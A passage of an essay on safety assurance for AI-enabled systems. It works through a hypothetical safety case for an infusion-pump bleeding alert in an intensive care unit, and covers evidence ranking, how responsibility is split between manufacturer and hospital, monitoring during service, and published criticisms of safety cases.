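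SACE does have a useful prompt for finding misleading information. Engineers often search for failures by applying guidewords such as "more" or "less" to each part of a design, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible". An analyst who applied this guideword to the dose that the pump sends to the patient's chart could recognise that the strength setting might be wrong.

The rules for writing requirements work better for equipment than for hospital wards. The recommended sentences have the form "the system shall", so a team can require the pump to sound an alert but has no obvious place to require the hospital to keep a nurse free to answer it. Even the requirement about distracting nurses is hard to test until somebody decides how many alarms are unnecessary.

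Hawkins says in a University of York article that assurance must include interactions between actors in the environment. Yet SACE's verification stage describes testing, simulation and formal proof, but not trials with users. SACE's activities also end before deployment, although its top claim covers the system's whole life. The SACE team leaves safety management in service and the legal and ethical questions to others.

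Preston and colleagues announced a human-centred assurance framework that would fit with AMLAS and SACE. They planned to base its first requirements on their review of the 22 projects and a scoping review of the literature, and then to carry out activities such as consensus work and focus groups. The July 2026 version of SACE does not cite such a framework, so a team that follows SACE still needs its own method for analysing the work system.

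### A worked argument

The hypothetical case below covers one interaction, between the pump that masks a patient's bleeding and the nurse who must detect it. The hospital has asked the manufacturer to add an alert for a rapidly rising dose.

- **Top claim:** If bleeding makes the pump raise a patient's dose by half within an hour, a nurse will recognise the danger and call a doctor within five minutes, in at least 95 per cent of cases, day or night.
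- **Context:** A 12-bed intensive care unit with single rooms, one nurse for every two patients, and version 2 of the pump's software.
- **Assumptions:** Nurses enter the right strength whenever they change a syringe. The unit gets no more than about 20 of these alerts a month, including false ones. Five minutes is soon enough to prevent serious harm.
- **Argument:** Four things have to happen one after another, and their time limits add up to five minutes.

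| Sub-claim | Time limit | Evidence | A result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump sounds the alert | 30 seconds | Bench tests with simulated patients; records of past patients who bled | The pump restarts its count at each syringe change and misses a rise |
| A nurse notices it | 1 minute | Sound measurements behind closed doors; unannounced drills | A nurse in the next room cannot hear it |
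| She reaches the patient | 2 minutes | Observation of night shifts; unannounced drills | The nearest nurses are turning another patient and cannot leave |
| She suspects bleeding and calls a doctor | 1½ minutes | Simulations in which nurses do not know what is wrong | Nurses silence the alert because the pressure is normal |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. The pump claim would be of the second kind. If the unit gave each nurse three patients, the claim might still be true, but the evidence would no longer support it.

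The assumptions can also fail in less obvious ways. If a nurse loads a double-strength syringe without changing the strength setting, the pump has to double its rate when she goes back to the usual strength, and the alert sounds even though the patient is not bleeding. After several false alerts like this, nurses could reasonably start to treat the alert as a side effect of changing syringes. Mistakes in setting the strength would then weaken the evidence about how nurses respond to the alert.

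Evidence can defeat a claim by contradicting it or by removing the reason to believe it. A drill in which the nurse took eight minutes would contradict the claim. If the hospital instead learns that a manager warned the night shift about the drills, the nurses may still be fast enough, but their drill times are no longer evidence of that. The assurer should fill in the last column of the table before anyone runs a drill, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

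Good results for each sub-claim are not enough either. If each of the four steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). For the whole sequence to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed nearly 99 per cent of the time. The steps are unlikely to be independent, since a nurse who is too busy to hear the alert is probably also too busy to come. The hospital therefore needs drills that cover the whole sequence.

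As with operators who have to catch a machine's mistakes, 95 per cent confidence takes 59 successful drills in a row, or 93 drills if one response is late. At two drills a week, 59 would take nearly seven months. Several hospitals could share the work, but only if their wards are similar enough for results from one to be evidence about another. Results from a ward with an open layout would be weak evidence about one with closed doors.

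In SACE's diagrams, a small black square marks a point that needs a further argument about confidence. The assurer could put one beside the list of four steps, because the top claim does not cover treatment. The patient may still bleed to death even if the nurse does everything right, because the only doctor on duty could be in the operating theatre.

### Ranking the evidence

For claims about what people will do at work, evidence from real work usually deserves the most weight. This is a rough ranking, from strongest to weakest.

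| Kind of evidence | Example for the pump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in service | Response times to real alerts over six months | It arrives after patients have already run the risk |
| Trial use | Response times on one ward, with extra staff standing by | The extra staff may make the ward safer than it will be later |
| Simulation | Nurses respond to a mannequin and a working pump | They expect something to happen |
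| Expert judgement | Senior nurses estimate how quickly colleagues would respond | They may forget the worst nights |
| Documents | A policy says that nurses must respond within a minute | It describes work-as-imagined |

The order depends on the claim. A month's trial on one ward might include no bleeding patients, while a simulation can include one every hour. The hospital's written policy is the natural place to start for a claim about who may change the target pressure, although an observer may find that other people change it too. A drill can't show whether five minutes is soon enough, so doctors have to judge that from how quickly bleeding patients get worse.

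Measurements can also turn a vague claim about understanding into one that an assurer can test. *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems* (Hentati and Moldovan, 2026) collects indicators for automated driving, including the mode confusion rate, which is the share of events in which a driver is wrong about the car's mode. A hospital could do something similar for the pump by having an observer ask the nurse, at random times, whether the dose has risen, fallen or stayed the same in the past hour, then check her answer against the pump's history. If a third of the answers are wrong, the display is not giving her the awareness assumed in the safety case.

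Hentati and Moldovan also separate perceived safety from objective safety. A nurse's trust in the pump matters because it affects how she uses it, but her feeling that it is safe should not count as evidence that it is. They drew their indicators from the literature, a workshop and meetings with human factors experts. They do not report results from trying the indicators on drivers, so the indicators are better used as a source of ideas than as a validated test.

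### Who holds which part

The manufacturer and the hospital each have to provide part of the safety case. The manufacturer can test whether the pump sounds its alert, but it cannot know how many nurses each hospital has at night. The hospital has that information in its rota but usually cannot inspect the software.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance asking infusion pump manufacturers to submit a safety case for approval.

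In England, the NHS's 2018 clinical safety standards for health IT apply to both manufacturers and the organisations that deploy their products. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess the clinical risks of its product and write a safety case, and DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to do the same for its own setting. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also divides duties between the providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, though these duties do not apply yet. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that complied would still have to work out how many other patients the nurse can look after while she oversees the pump.

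Dividing the safety case creates a risk that each side will rely on the other for the same step. The manufacturer might claim in its case that a trained nurse will deal with any alert, while the hospital claims in its own that the manufacturer has shown the alert to be effective. Nobody would then have tested whether a nurse who hears the alert suspects bleeding. To prevent this, the manufacturer can list every assumption it makes about the hospital, and the hospital can support each one with evidence or reject it.

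The list also helps when something changes. If the manufacturer lowers the alert threshold from a 50 per cent rise to 30 per cent, the pump will catch more bleeds but also give more false alerts. The manufacturer's tests may show an improvement while the hospital's evidence about how nurses respond goes out of date. A contract could require the manufacturer to announce such changes early enough for the hospital to repeat some drills.

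Patients write no part of the safety case, although they bear most of the risk. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point about cars, where engineers judge whether a risk is acceptable on behalf of passengers and other road users. They want developers to record and communicate the basis for that judgement. For the pump, this would mean telling patients or their families, in plain language, why the hospital thinks a five-minute response is good enough.

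### How people's adaptation makes a case out of date

A safety case can become wrong even if nobody changes the pump or the rota. After three months, nurses may have learned that most alerts come just after a syringe change, and begun to finish what they are doing before they respond. This is sensible in most cases but dangerous in a few, and it means the claim in the safety case that nurses respond at once is no longer true.

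Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, expect real operation to invalidate some of the assumptions in a safety case, especially those about how people interact with the technology. An analyst uses their two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how design features help people anticipate events and stay in control in various scenarios, and records the conditions under which each claim holds. The analyst repeats the process on a schedule and whenever a signal suggests that the case needs revision.

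For the pump, it is useful to ask what comes next. Once the pump reaches the maximum rate the doctor has set, it can no longer compensate for bleeding, and the patient's blood pressure drops. A nurse who sees only the current pressure gets no warning. If the screen also showed that the pump would reach its limit in 20 minutes at the present trend, she could act before then. An analyst who asked only whether nurses could read the screen might miss the need for this forecast.

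The assurer also has to decide in advance how many late responses should trigger a review. Suppose the unit gets 20 alerts a month. If 5 per cent of responses are late, as the claim allows, she should expect about one late response a month. The chance of four or more is 1.6 per cent, so four would be a reasonable trigger. If the true share of late responses has risen to 20 per cent, this trigger has a 59 per cent chance of detecting the change in any one month and an 83 per cent chance of detecting it within two. A lower trigger would detect it sooner but would cause more unnecessary reviews.

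Some signals come from elsewhere in the work system and need no statistics. The assurer should revisit the assumptions when the software is updated, the number of patients per nurse changes, the syringe supplier changes, or the nurse who trained everyone else leaves.

Software can do some of the monitoring. Hawkins and colleagues recommend considering a monitor, independent of the components it checks, that looks for gradual deterioration as well as unsafe behaviour. *ACCESS* (2024) goes further and presents a method for engineering a system around an evolving assurance case, which moves some of the assurance work from development to operation. Its example is an autonomous underwater vehicle, whose assurance case includes formal verification of the safety controller. A monitor inside a pump could likewise record how long each alert lasts before someone silences it. It could not record whether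 the nurse who silenced the alert looked at the patient, so someone would still have to visit the ward to find out.

### Other recent proposals

SACE leads to an argument about safety. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) covers a wider set of ten performance areas, including safety, resilience, human factors, liability and efficiency. In a seven-step cycle, the design team assesses performance in these areas under critical scenarios, then evaluates the combined result, including its uncertainties and trade-offs. Based on this evaluation, the team either revises the design at its current level of maturity or develops it in more detail.

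The framework tracks maturity through human readiness levels as well as the technology readiness levels that engineers already use. The human levels are useful because a product can be finished long before the people who have to work with it are ready. For example, a pump might pass all its bench tests and reach a high technology level before the hospital has decided who may change the target pressure.

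Stroeve and colleagues illustrate the framework with an AI-based system that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft. Evaluating several areas together is risky because a large gain in efficiency could offset a small loss of safety. An assurer using the framework should set a minimum for safety before anyone compares the other areas. The example supports the conclusion that the framework is viable, since it shows that people can carry out the steps, but it does not show that the framework finds hazards that SACE or STPA would miss.

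In defence, the draft international standard IEC 63187 takes people into account from the start of a system's life. Inge, Potiron and colleagues (2025) argue in *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety* that engineers should treat people as part of a system's architecture and design, not only as possible causes of failure. The draft builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the existing standard for the systems engineering life cycle. In December 2025, Inge and colleagues expected it to be published during 2026. For a project like the pump, this approach would include the hospital's duties in the requirements, which SACE's "the system shall" wording does not readily allow. Engineers who have never visited a ward may still do this work badly, even if a standard requires it.

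*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares AI assurance with two older traditions, one for human organisations and one for software. It combines them into 20 precepts and finds that some of the organisational precepts apply to AI more directly than they do through software assurance. This may help explain why accountability and oversight cause so much concern when projects treat AI as ordinary software. Practitioners at a workshop identified gaps in data governance, explainability and teamwork between people and autonomous systems. The workshop tested face validity, meaning whether the precepts looked right to experienced people, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

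### Doubts about safety cases

Many engineers distrust evidence from interviews and observation because nobody can say how much confidence it provides. An assurer cannot turn ten interviews into a probability. Safety cases in general have this problem. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists, among other published criticisms, that they do not capture confidence and uncertainty well. A neat diagram can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

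Such evidence can refute a claim more easily than it can support one. A single night on which no nurse could leave her patient disproves the claim that somebody is always free, while twenty nights without such a problem do much less to support it. To find out how often the problem occurs, the assurer needs drills or records. If she has neither, she should say so in the safety case and leave a wider safety margin, for instance by keeping the old schedule of bedside checks.

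Another criticism on the same list is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, since people write them to show that a system is safe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, cites Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss, which was scathing about the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

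An independent reviewer helps, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that design reviewers for high-risk systems may need to come from a different organisation. But a reviewer who reads only the finished case sees only the evidence its writers chose. Giving somebody time and money to try to defeat the claims is a stronger protection. For the pump, this could be a nurse from another hospital who chooses the hour of each drill and has access to every result, including unfavourable ones. Her report should go directly to the person who decides whether to use the pump, not through the project manager.

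The hardest criticism to answer is that an assurer has no rule for when to stop, partly because people disagree about how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three standards for autonomous cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. The disagreement is about values, so a better hazard analysis would not have settled it.

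Analysts can decide when to stop looking for hazards partly by estimating how many they have missed. If two analysts study the same ward separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate. Suppose one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first one's hazards. If she found half of all the hazards, there are about 30 in total. Together the two lists contain 25, so about five are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

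The estimate is probably too low, because hazards obvious to one analyst tend to be obvious to the other, and some may be invisible to both. It also gives fatal and trivial hazards equal weight. Still, an overlap of two out of 15 would be a clear sign that the analysis should continue. If the overlap is large and further night shifts turn up nothing that would change a claim, the hospital would probably be better off spending the remaining money on drills or another nurse.
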